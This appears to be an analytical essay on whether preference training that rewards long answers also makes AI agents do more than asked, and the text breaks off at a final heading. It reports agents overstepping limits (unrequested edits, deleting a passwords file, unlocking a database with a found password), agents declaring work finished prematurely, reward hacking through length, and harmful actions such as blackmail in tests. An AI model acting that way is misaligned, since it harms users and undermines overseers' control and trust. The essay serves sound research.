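# Whether verbosity bias in text carries over to expansive action by AI agents

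## Verbosity bias, expansive action and what a link between them would be

Verbosity bias is the tendency of graders, human or AI, to score a longer text above a shorter one of equal quality. The term also covers the habit that language models trained on such scores tend to develop of writing more than the content needs. AI agents are language models that can run commands, edit files and use accounts. Expansive action is an agent's habit of doing more than its task needs. Whether training that lengthens a model's text also makes it act more expansively is an open question, and much of the difficulty is in defining what counts as "more".

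### How preference training works

A language model is a program that continues text. It learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge amount of text, so at first it is good at continuing documents but poor at answering requests. Developers then train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. The next step is harder because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

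Developers usually get around this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Graders compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes these picks, called preference data, as a proxy for goals that developers cannot specify exactly. The developers use the picks to train a second model, called the reward model, to give any answer a single score. Then the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

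The score is only a stand-in for usefulness. If training optimizes the score hard enough, it keeps rising while the answers stop improving and eventually get worse. One of Lambert's examples is a model that learns to write verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well but are no more helpful than before. Developers now also train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. These outcome rewards don't reward length in itself.

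### What "at equal quality" means

Longer answers are often better, so a grader that picks the longer one may be right. To separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested AI graders on pairs of an answer and a padded version of it, and on pairs of a complete answer and a truncated one. A grader that responds only to length picks the longer text in both kinds of pair, while one that responds to quality picks the complete answer over the truncated one but has no reason to prefer the padded version. Three of the five graders favoured padding, with a bias between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. A Claude model leaned slightly the other way, at −0.12. All four picked the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time, so the three that favoured padding did so despite being able to detect differences in quality.

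The bias also appears in speech. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every audio model tested favoured the longer of two spoken answers rated equal in quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that preference was associated with lower scores on safety-critical measures. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data.

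### Agents and three kinds of expansive action

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, contrasts its coding agent with a chatbot that answers a question and waits. The agent reads files, runs commands and makes changes while the user watches or walks away. Each of these actions is a tool call, and the agent reads the result of each call before choosing the next. The full record of a run is its trajectory. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools and determines when the agent must ask permission.

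Suppose a user writes to such an agent, "`parse_date` crashes on an empty string. It should return `None`. Please fix it." This example comes from *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026), where the human developer's fix adds two lines. An agent can overdo this job in at least three ways, and each needs a different measurement.

- **More steps.** The agent reads forty files and runs the whole test suite four times, then adds the same two lines. Counting tool calls, tokens or minutes picks this up; comparing the code before and after does not.
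- **More resources touched.** The agent edits other files, installs a date library, or starts further agents to check its work. Here one counts the distinct files, processes and accounts that the run read or changed.
- **A wider task.** The agent decides that date handling needs an overhaul and adds support for six new formats. No simple count will do, because someone has to compare the work with the request.

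An agent can widen its task with little activity, for example by rewriting a whole module in a single call. It can also search for an hour without changing anything. Widening can happen even when the user hasn't asked for a change. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes agents that treat a question as an instruction to edit. If the user had only asked why `parse_date` crashes, even the perfect two-line fix would have widened the task.

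### Large, unneeded and unauthorised

A large change is not necessarily excessive. To measure excess, Goel and colleagues took 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, split each final patch (the set of changes the agent submits) into blocks, removed the blocks one at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. In their version of the date bug, the agent submits four blocks: the fix, a type check, a debugging log line and a renamed variable. Only the fix is needed to pass the tests, so the patch scores one in four.

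Real patches did much better. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python coding tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and another 13% were documentation. Many reviewers would welcome an extra test, such as one for the empty string. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed to pass the task's tests, against 86.4% in the developers' patches. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if it made the program behave as the developer's version did, the agents fell 4.5 points behind. The warning about patch size holds under either count. So does the less comforting result that 89% of the code blocks not needed to pass the tests changed what the program does.

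A small patch can also be too broad. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task to add one option to a table writer in Astropy, an astronomy library. A single agent did it in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. A version with a reviewer and a critic wrote 32 lines, removed a stable variable, added a method that nobody had requested, and failed. During planning, the reviewer had asked what would happen if a user called that method separately, and the main agent wrote code to address the concern. The two patches differ by only eight lines, so a measure of size would barely distinguish them.

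Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, treat whether the user authorised an action as a separate question from whether the agent can do the job. They define an action as out of scope when the request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive place, such as the user's command history or SSH keys. In their leading example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. The agent completes the task by deleting the rubbish, but it also acts out of scope by deleting an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the production passwords.

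Neither property implies the other. Renaming a variable inside `parse_date` is unneeded, but most users would consider it part of the request. Reading forty ordinary source files is also within scope under this definition, even if it is wasteful. Conversely, if the agent can only test its fix against a locked database, and unlocks it with a password it finds in a colleague's folder, that step is necessary for the test but nobody authorised it.

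### Long reports and broad changes

When the agent finishes the date bug it writes the user a closing message. The length of that message and the breadth of the change can vary freely:

| | Short message | Long message |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow change** | Two new lines, and one sentence to say that empty strings now return `None` | The same two lines, then six paragraphs on the cause, the alternatives and possible future work |
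| **Broad change** | A rewritten date module, a new library and edits in nine files, reported as "Fixed." | The same rewrite, with an explanation for every file |

A long message about a narrow change takes the user some extra time to read. Rewriting a whole module and reporting only "Fixed." is worse, but anyone who judged the agent by the length of its message would call it restrained.

The developers' own guides suggest that real models occupy more than one of these boxes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as inclined to detailed, formatted replies but careful about task boundaries. The guide also says the model is readier than its predecessors to ask the user a question, and sometimes slower to delegate work than a developer would like. Yet on small coding jobs it may run broader tests than the task requires. So one model can write at length and take extra steps while keeping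 to a narrow task. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes the company's recent models as less verbose than earlier ones, but warns that two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, tend to create extra files and add flexibility that nobody requested. Its sample instruction for curbing this says that a bug fix does not need the surrounding code cleaned up. These are vendors' descriptions for customers, without published measurements behind them, but they are enough to show that "does too much" covers more than one trait.

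### Three positions and what each predicts

On the carry-over view, training that lengthens a model's text teaches it something like a general rule that more is better, which also affects its tool calls. If developers then train the model to write shorter text and change nothing else, the agent should also take fewer steps, touch fewer files and stay closer to the request. On the shared-cause view, graders reward both long answers and busy trajectories, so the same model develops both habits without either causing the other. On the separate-habits view, long text comes from graders' preferences about prose, while expansive action comes from other sources, such as vague requests, training on long tasks or a harness that never prompts for permission. On both of these last two views, training only for shorter text should leave the agent's actions unchanged, in the shared-cause case because busy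 trajectories are still rewarded.

The obvious experiment therefore tests carry-over but cannot distinguish between the other two positions. To do that, researchers would have to test whether people and reward models give higher scores to trajectories with more actions when the result is the same, and whether agents take fewer actions once the extra ones no longer raise the score.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test. The obvious experiment would be to train one copy of a model to write shorter messages, give both copies the same tasks in the same harness, and count steps, resources used and widened tasks. This is harder to run cleanly than it sounds, because the same process produces a model's words and its tool calls. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* notes that, with thinking switched off, the model occasionally writes a tool call into its visible reply as plain text, and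 the call never runs. A length penalty on everything the model produces would penalize tool calls directly, so a drop in action would not be evidence of carry-over. The penalty has to apply only to messages to the user. Even then, a null result would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because a habit of expansive action learned from training on long text might persist after the messages became shorter.

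Wordy replies and expansive action often occur together, as they do in Opus 5. Anthropic says in the model's system card, its published safety assessment, that its replies tend to be longer and more detailed than is desirable. In the prompting guide, Anthropic adds that the model writes longer files, starts helper agents more readily than its predecessors, and can add steps that nobody requested. This pattern is consistent with all three positions. Carry-over and shared cause both predict it, and on the separate-habits view, two unrelated changes could have arrived in the same release, since a new model differs from the last one in many ways. Anthropic gives separate instructions for reply length and task scope, and turning down the setting for how much the model thinks does not reliably shorten its replies. This hints at separate habits, but habits that are controlled separately could still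 have a common origin.

Ten models from one developer provide much less evidence than ten independent models would, because they share data, graders and training methods. A model that shows one habit without the other, such as GPT-6 Astra, does not refute carry-over, because later training may have reduced one habit and left the other.

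## How training rewards long answers and what models may learn from it

Verbosity bias can carry over to tool calls only if a model that learns to write long answers also learns something that applies to tool calls. Whether it does depends on which property of long answers the reward model scores highly and how strongly training reinforces that property. Simple arithmetic shows that even a slight preference for length among graders can produce strong reinforcement.

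### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a reward model's score has two parts:

score = quality + *a* × length

The coefficient *a* is the number of points that each extra token adds. A real reward model is a neural network with no separate length term, but researchers can fit a line like this to its scores to estimate how much they depend on length.

The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices. It gives the chance that a grader prefers answer A to answer B as

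P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. Now take two answers of equal quality, pad one of them with 300 extra tokens, and let *a* be 0.002. The padding adds 0.002 × 300 = 0.6 points, so the padded answer wins about 65% of the time. The inference also runs the other way. If graders choose the padded answer in 65% of such pairs, a reward model that fits their choices will have a coefficient near 0.002.

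The next stage of training magnifies this mild 65% preference. Developers train the language model to maximize its score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the standard solution, in which the fully optimized model assigns each answer its original probability times exp(score / β), where β is the weight of the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

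When two answers are equally good, the quality terms cancel, and optimization multiplies the odds of the padded answer against the concise one by exp(0.6 / β). With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, that factor is exp(6), or about 400, which is the graders' 1.82-to-1 odds raised to the tenth power. A model that used to write one padded answer for every hundred concise ones would now write about four for every concise one.

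Training magnifies differences in quality in the same way, so an answer that scores 0.6 points higher for being correct gains just as much. Training still often increases length more than quality, because a weak model can always add 300 tokens but can't always find the right answer.

Real preference data may be less skewed than 65%. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate by Findeis and colleagues (2025), who gave an AI annotator a single rule, to prefer the longer answer. Its choices matched 57.1% of human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models. Some of the excess over 50% must reflect real quality, but if it were all length bias, a penalty weight of 0.1 would still multiply the odds of a longer answer by 17.

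The formula describes where training would end up, but real runs can stop far short of that point. In one *Reward Bias Substitution* run, a small Llama model trained for 600 steps at a penalty weight of only 0.02, with no correction for length. Its answers grew from 192 tokens to 204, under a cap of 256. The formula's prediction also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all the rankings unchanged but has the same effect as halving the penalty weight, which would turn the factor of 400 into more than 160,000. A benchmark that only counts correct rankings therefore does little to predict how much padding a model will learn.

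### Length bias in current reward models

The effect is about as old as RLHF for language models. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize text, and the summaries grew longer over training. Controlling for length reduced the gain in human preference. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, October 2023) focused on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* credits it with showing that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in preference datasets, and that the resulting growth in length can inflate benchmark scores.

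Some developers have since curated their data to remove the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured the bias that remains in five open reward models: an older one built on DeBERTa and four that ranked at or near the top of a public leaderboard.

| Reward model | Score–length correlation across prompts | Score–length correlation within a prompt | Picks the correct answer when it is concise | Picks the correct answer when it is verbose |
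|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.611 | 0.168 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | 79.3% | 67.5% |

The correlations across prompts look alarming, but they mix answers to different questions. Some questions need long answers, and good answers to those will be both long and high-scoring. The within-prompt figures come from 64 answers to the same request, which is closer to what training compares, and they are much smaller. (They also use a different set of prompts and a different correlation measure, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide.)

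The last two columns come from a cleaner test. For each of a set of school maths problems, Fein and colleagues compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171, and then with a rewrite of the correct one that averaged 477. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar and did well only when the correct answer was much longer. The four newer models showed the opposite bias. AllenAI's model, for example, preferred the wrong answer to the verbose correct one 44% of the time. Fein and colleagues suggest that the curation meant to remove length bias overcorrected.

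The bias has survived, but whether it favours longer or shorter answers now depends on the model and the task. Three of the four newer models still tend to favour longer answers to open-ended requests but penalize length in maths. This matters for carry-over because a current model's preference training may not have pushed it towards longer text. Commercial developers generally keep their reward models private, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table their agents resemble.

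Bias removed before training can also return during it. *MiniMax-M1* (MiniMax, 2025) describes training a large reasoning model with another language model as the judge of its open-ended answers. The judge preferred longer outputs regardless of how good the reasoning was. MiniMax varied the lengths in the judge's training data, added adversarial examples and changed its architecture, but such measures "frequently failed to prevent length bias during RL training". Its engineers then monitored training for answers that grew longer without any gain in task success, and recalibrated the judge whenever they found them. The report gives no figures for how often they had to recalibrate.

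A correction tested in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows one way that such a repair can fail. The method, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across prompts it worked almost perfectly on the five reward models, cutting the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and all four newer models now favoured shorter answers. On maths problems the same method left all five favouring longer ones. (Fein and Lamparth worked on both studies, so they are not independent.)

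### Longer reasoning under outcome rewards

Models also write more when no grader prefers long answers. MiniMax rewarded correct answers in maths, logic and programming, then raised the cap on output in stages from 40,000 tokens to 80,000. The version with the higher cap scored 76.9% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 74.6% for the earlier version, and 86.8% against 80.1% on a set of logic puzzles. A model with more room to reason can catch more of its own mistakes, so a reward for correct answers can favour length indirectly. However, the later version had also trained further on harder problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The later version also scored lower, at 63.5% against 67.8%, on a test in which an agent uses tools to serve retail customers.

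Outcome training can also produce useless length because of how the algorithm assigns credit. GRPO, a common training method, compares several answers to the same question and gives each a positive or negative score. In its original form, it then divides that score by the answer's length, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token. If a wrong answer scores −1, each token receives −0.01 in a 100-token answer but −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) credits work on a variant called Dr. GRPO with finding and removing this bias. MiniMax saw a related problem as it raised the length cap. Wrong answers lengthened much faster than right ones, which MiniMax attributed to how its own method normalized and averaged the training signal.

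Wordiness that arises this way is poor evidence about whether verbosity carries over to an agent's actions. The model has not learned what graders prefer, so it has no learned preference for "more" that could spread to what it does.

Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer that a grader checks one by one, are harder to classify. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) saw answers grow longer under rubric-based training as well. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them. There was no such link for criteria that required something to be absent. The training rewarded answers for covering more points, and they became longer as they did so.

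### More tokens or more visible effort

The rubric result points to an ambiguity in ordinary preference data. A long answer usually also shows more work, such as additional steps, a check of the result, or an alternative the user might consider. When graders prefer it, they could be responding to the length or to the visible work. A reward model trained on their choices could learn either feature, or some mixture.

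If the 300 extra tokens in the earlier padded answer contain three extra steps of visible work, its 0.6-point gain could come from a reward of 0.002 per token, or from a reward of 0.2 per step with nothing for tokens. As long as a step takes about 100 tokens, every pair of answers fits both explanations equally well, and collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. *Reward Bias Substitution* makes the general point that no number of comparisons can fully determine the true reward, and that a feature that matters can look identical to one that merely accompanies it.

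The two explanations separate once the model acts. Take the agent with the `parse_date` bug, and suppose that it values its actions in the way the chat data taught it:

| After the two-line fix, the agent... | Value at 0.002 per token | Value at 0.2 per visible step |
|---|---|---|
| writes a 300-token message that repeats itself | 0.6 | 0 |
| reruns the test suite with a 20-token command | 0.04 | 0.2 |

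An agent that learned to produce more tokens would write a long message but have only a weak reason to run more commands, since commands are short. An agent that learned to show more effort would gain nothing from repeating itself, but it could keep rerunning tests and opening files, even if its final message was only "Fixed." Carry-over in the strong sense therefore requires the agent to have learned something like showing effort.

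Even then, the table depends on the assumption that the model treats a command as a kind of effort. Chat data cannot establish this because they contain no commands. A model might learn that worked steps are valuable in an explanation without generalizing that to anything else.

### What rewritten answers show

Researchers can find out which feature a reward model has learned by editing an answer so that only one property changes. Fein and colleagues ran a similar test. They compared a reward model's internal activity on verbose and concise versions of the same correct maths answer, found the direction that separated them, and erased it. The DeBERTa model's success rate with verbose answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its rate with concise ones. On a separate benchmark, the correlation between its scores and answer length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. A single, fairly simple feature therefore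 appears to account for most of that model's length bias.

The erased direction may represent token count, visible effort or both. Fein and colleagues produced the verbose versions by asking a language model to add explanation, detail each step thoroughly and include more context, which is also a fair description of visible effort.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, come closer to separating them. They took about 50,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred one was longer, and had a language model rewrite answers. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by inserting filler, repeating sentences or cutting redundant ones. Others kept the length but changed the content, for instance by removing details or substituting other information. Kim and colleagues counted a pair as length-biased if the reward model reversed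 its choice in more than half of the comparisons where only length had changed, which happened in 47.4% of pairs.

Filler and repeated sentences add tokens without adding work, so the result suggests that length alone can decide many comparisons. It doesn't show how common length bias is in general, because the longer answer was preferred in every original pair. The reward models were also weak. On RewardBench, where guessing should score about 50%, the baseline scored 48.6% before retraining and 50.6% after. A model that unreliable might reverse some choices just because the answers were reworded, and Kim and colleagues report no control in which they reworded answers without changing length or meaning.

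The retraining results are more persuasive. Kim and colleagues trained the reward model on the rewritten pairs and then used it to train a language model. That model's answers were 45% shorter than those of a model trained on the original rewards, and its length-adjusted win rate against a fixed opponent was 37.2%, compared with 19.0%. An older method called ODIN shortened answers slightly more, but its adjusted win rate was only 12.2%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. Much of the length in the original model's answers seems to have been unnecessary.

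None of these experiments compares answers that differ only in visible effort. When Kim and colleagues held length fixed, they made the content worse, so a reward model that picked the better answer was responding to quality. A decisive test would hold both length and quality fixed and vary only the amount of work shown, for example by comparing a plain explanation with one of the same length that includes two superfluous checks. The results would show whether reward models favor visible effort itself, which an agent could then learn from them. The evidence so far supports only a preference for longer answers.

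### Where the pressure goes when length is corrected

If a reward model has learned several related features, suppressing one leaves the others available. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this problem. Its main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the Skywork-Llama reward model while subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

The penalty shortened the answers from an average of 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the largest. Accuracy stayed at about 61% on multiple-choice questions but fell from 56% to 41% on open trivia questions, where the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. None of these changes happened in the runs without a penalty, so ordinary RLHF did not cause them.

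A plausible explanation is that the model learned to drop hedges because doing so raises its reward in two ways. Fein and colleagues found that when a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Hedges also make an answer longer. At the largest length penalty, ten tokens of hedging such as "I'm not entirely sure" lower the reward by 0.8 points, in addition to anything the reward model takes off for the doubt. This explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, which might just be damage from a heavy penalty. The accuracy estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers one small model and one reward model.

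A length penalty may also encourage other behaviours, which seem to differ from one set-up to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* also analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could in principle encourage flattery. In the training runs, however, the penalty had no significant effect on whether the model gave in to a user's pushback. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same form of penalty to other models and noticed over-cautious refusals instead, although they didn't compare these with a model trained without the penalty.

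Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers won't show whether training will produce a new bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this by constructing four cases that differ only in the starting language model. The reward model, the correction, the test answers and every possible score on those answers are the same in all four. Yet training succeeds without side effects in one case and leads to a new bias or a loss of quality in others. To find out what training will do, researchers have to train a model, or at least select answers, with the corrected reward and then measure the traits they were not trying to change.

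For an agent, one of those traits should be the number of actions it takes. Suppose developers subtract 0.002 points per token to correct the length bias. If the reward model adds 0.002 points per token, this cancels the bias everywhere. If it instead adds 0.2 points per visible step, the correction also appears to work in chat, where a step takes 100 tokens and so loses 0.2 points. But a 20-token command to run tests loses only 0.04 points, so every unnecessary test run still gains 0.16. The agent would write short messages but take unnecessary actions. No published experiment has looked for this pattern, and the one in *Reward Bias Substitution* could not have found it, because its model answered single questions without tools.

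## The case that one learned preference drives both

Nobody appears to have argued in print that training a model to write longer text makes it act more expansively as an agent. Anyone weighing the case for carry-over has to reconstruct it from claims about related questions.

Two sources come close to claiming that one learned preference drives both. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for over-long answers, reports that many models write at length when a request contains too little information to act on. It interprets this as a tendency towards "proactive, generic assistance" when asking the user a question would have been better. That description would also fit an agent that widens its task, but the benchmark tests chatbots. *Refine After Generation* (2026), a blog post on coding agents, describes work by Luo, Keung and colleagues on "patch verbosity"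 in 28 automated program-repair systems. Their remedy trims a patch after the system has written it, which could work whatever made the patch too big. Using the word "verbosity" for both long answers and large patches is weak evidence that they have the same cause.

As reconstructed here, the argument is that the same network writes an agent's prose and its tool calls, so a learned tendency to keep going could affect both. Graders who rewarded long answers may have been rewarding visible thoroughness, which extra tests and files display as well as extra paragraphs do. Researchers have also repeatedly seen narrow training change a model's behaviour far outside the training data.

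### One network writes the prose and the tool calls

A tool call is text that the model writes token by token, and the harness recognises the format and runs the command. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed how seventeen agent frameworks determine that a run is over. In Anthropic's framework, the agent keeps taking turns until the model writes a message with no tool call in it, and OpenAI's uses nearly the same rule. A run therefore ends much as a chat answer does, when the model finishes a message that doesn't call a tool. If training has made a model slow to finish its messages, it might be slow to finish its runs too.

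Whether that follows depends on how training made the messages longer. Suppose an agent has fixed the `parse_date` bug and written one sentence to say so. It can now end the message, write another sentence or open a tool call, with the invented probabilities in the top row:

| | End the message | More prose | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Training cuts the odds of ending to a third | 33% | 50% | 17% |
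| Training triples the odds of more prose | 38% | 56% | 6% |

Training a model to be less likely to stop and training it to be more likely to write prose lengthen its messages by a similar amount. But the first raises the chance of a needless tool call by two-thirds, while the second lowers it by more than a third, because the model writes prose where it might have called a tool. Verbosity bias therefore carries over to action only if training worked mainly by making the model less likely to stop.

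Researchers have some evidence about where models make these decisions. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, and adding a fixed list of numbers to them can change the model's behaviour, which is called steering. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that the activations of mid-sized chat models contain an estimate of how much of the answer remains, even before the first word. Steering with this estimate changed how long the model wrote in the one combination of model and task tested, but the paper did not check whether adding a random list would do the same. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) lengthened or shortened a model's reasoning by steering its activations away from or towards a region associated with finishing, though strong steering mostly produced loops.

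Tool calling has its own direction in a model's activations. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, collected 500 pairs of coding prompts in which changing one verb, such as "write" to "discuss", made Qwen3-8B answer in prose instead of calling a tool. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction. In long technical-support runs, adding this direction turned 70% of prose replies into tool calls, and subtracting it prevented 37% of tool calls. A random direction of the same size changed almost nothing. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, moved five models from never calling a tool to calling one at least 82% of the time. A direction extracted using search, a calculator and Python also made calls to six other tools, including email, less likely. So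 models seem to have a general readiness to call tools, and preference training could in principle raise it by accident.

One difficulty is that models stop writing prose and stop calling tools in different contexts, and context strongly affects whether they act. In Gong and colleagues' prompts, the tendency to call a tool came mostly from the harness's instructions on how to format a call. Without those instructions the model hardly ever called one, and with them alone it nearly always did, whichever verb the request contained. An ordinary chat answer is written without such instructions. The tool-call direction also separates calling a tool from replying in prose, so in these experiments producing more text is the alternative to acting.

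Some agents also stop too soon, so any general reluctance to stop would have to coexist with that failure. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines continuing after the final answer and quitting before the task is done as separate failures. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that write a few easy tests and declare the job finished once those tests pass.

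A defender of carry-over can answer that different contexts don't rule out a shared tendency. Gong and colleagues' direction came from short coding prompts and still worked in support runs with thousands of tokens of history and dozens of tools. But both settings involve tool use, so this doesn't show transfer from text to actions. Steering a model towards longer text and counting its tool calls would settle this part of the argument, but nobody appears to have published that measurement. A shared network makes carry-over possible, but as the table shows, it doesn't determine whether a tendency towards longer text would come with more action or less.

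### Actions can display thoroughness

If graders were rewarding visible effort in long answers, an agent can show similar effort when it edits code. Instead of a paragraph on alternatives, it can add support for six more date formats; instead of a caveat, a defensive type check; and instead of a background section, a new documentation file. The extra edits that Goel and colleagues counted in agents' patches were mostly tests and documentation, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that had learned either to look thorough or to follow good engineering habits.

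One objection is that users see an extra paragraph in an answer, but they don't see much of an agent's work unless they open the trajectory. A model that has learned to display thoroughness therefore has a reason to write about checks but no particular reason to run them. However, an agent can truthfully report only the checks it has run, so an honest model must do more to display more. This reply makes the claim narrower and easier to test, because the extra work should then consist of things worth mentioning in the closing message, such as test runs, new files and added features. A preference for displaying thoroughness wouldn't explain why an agent rereads forty source files without mentioning it.

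A harder problem is that thoroughness may not be a single trait, even in text. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* found that some models answer simple factual questions almost as briefly as possible but write far too much in reply to vague requests, or to coding requests that need a one-line answer. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each and classified the runs on 23 habits, including when the agent asks questions and how it uses tools. Models kept recognisable profiles across entirely different sets of tasks, which is consistent with carry-over because it means the habits depend on the model as well as the task.

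The habits did not all vary together, though. Claude and Qwen models both tended to run code before and after giving their main answer, but Claude models then usually suggested several next steps, while Qwen models more often suggested none. When Song and colleagues prompted agents to change their habits, some habits shifted easily and others barely changed. Fine-tuning a model on another model's trajectories changed only part of its profile. If a single preference for thoroughness drove all the habits, changing one should also change the others. These results are only a reason for doubt, because prompting is a much shallower intervention than preference training.

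### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

The best-known evidence that training a model on one task can change its behavior on others comes from Betley and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

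In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated this at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, with 6,000 questions in each. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Copies trained on correct advice did not change in this way, so the content of the answers was responsible. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, which is relevant because preference training also works through a score. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that 27% to 35% of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

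Wang and colleagues also found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that they called a "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. If training on bad car advice strengthens this persona, training on padded answers might strengthen something like an overeager assistant persona, which would also lead the model to add software features nobody requested. Nobody appears to have looked for such a persona in a model's activations, and the persona explanation is disputed.

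All of this is text-to-text. Two other studies trained models on text and then gave them tools.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional tests where it had tools and a motive. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of runs. Fine-tuning it on about 30 million tokens of similar scenarios, in which the assistant behaved well, lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also reasoned about the assistant's values, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such data. Training on 3 million tokens of chat in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice worked as well as the 85 million tokens, although the chats contained no tool use.

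This is the best evidence that something a model learns in conversation can govern its tool calls, but it is less helpful for verbosity than it looks. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (the document that sets out the values Anthropic intends for it), the rate was 19%, little better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues think the data worked because the model learned ethical reasoning from it along with the right answers. A padded answer contains no reasons for its padding, so a model would have no principle to apply when it uses tools. According to the same article, Anthropic's earlier chat-based safety training had not been enough for agents.

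The other study is a closer parallel because its training was harmless. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model wrote its own answers, and training reinforced each token that a teacher model would have been more likely to write. One copy practised maths only in text. This training carried over very strongly to action, but in the direction of less tool use. When the researchers then gave that copy maths problems and a Python tool, it tried to use the tool in 14.4% of runs, down from 70.4% before training. Its accuracy rose from 16.7% to 38.0%.

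Another copy was trained on household tasks in a text-based simulation, where an agent can find things out only by acting. In customer service, this copy should have waited for replies, but it often asked the user for an ID and, in the same message, looked up an example ID from the tool's documentation. In 55.8% of its runs, it made at least one call that depended on information or permission it had requested but not yet received, up from 0.5%. Its success rate fell from 41.5% to 6.6%. Yet on maths problems it used its Python tool in 11.5% of runs, far less than the original model.

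So one course of training made a model hasty with tools in one setting and sparing with them in another, which is hard to reconcile with a single learned preference for doing more. Neither course of training targeted length, so the study doesn't test verbosity itself. One small model also may not represent current commercial agents.

### Why length might not spread

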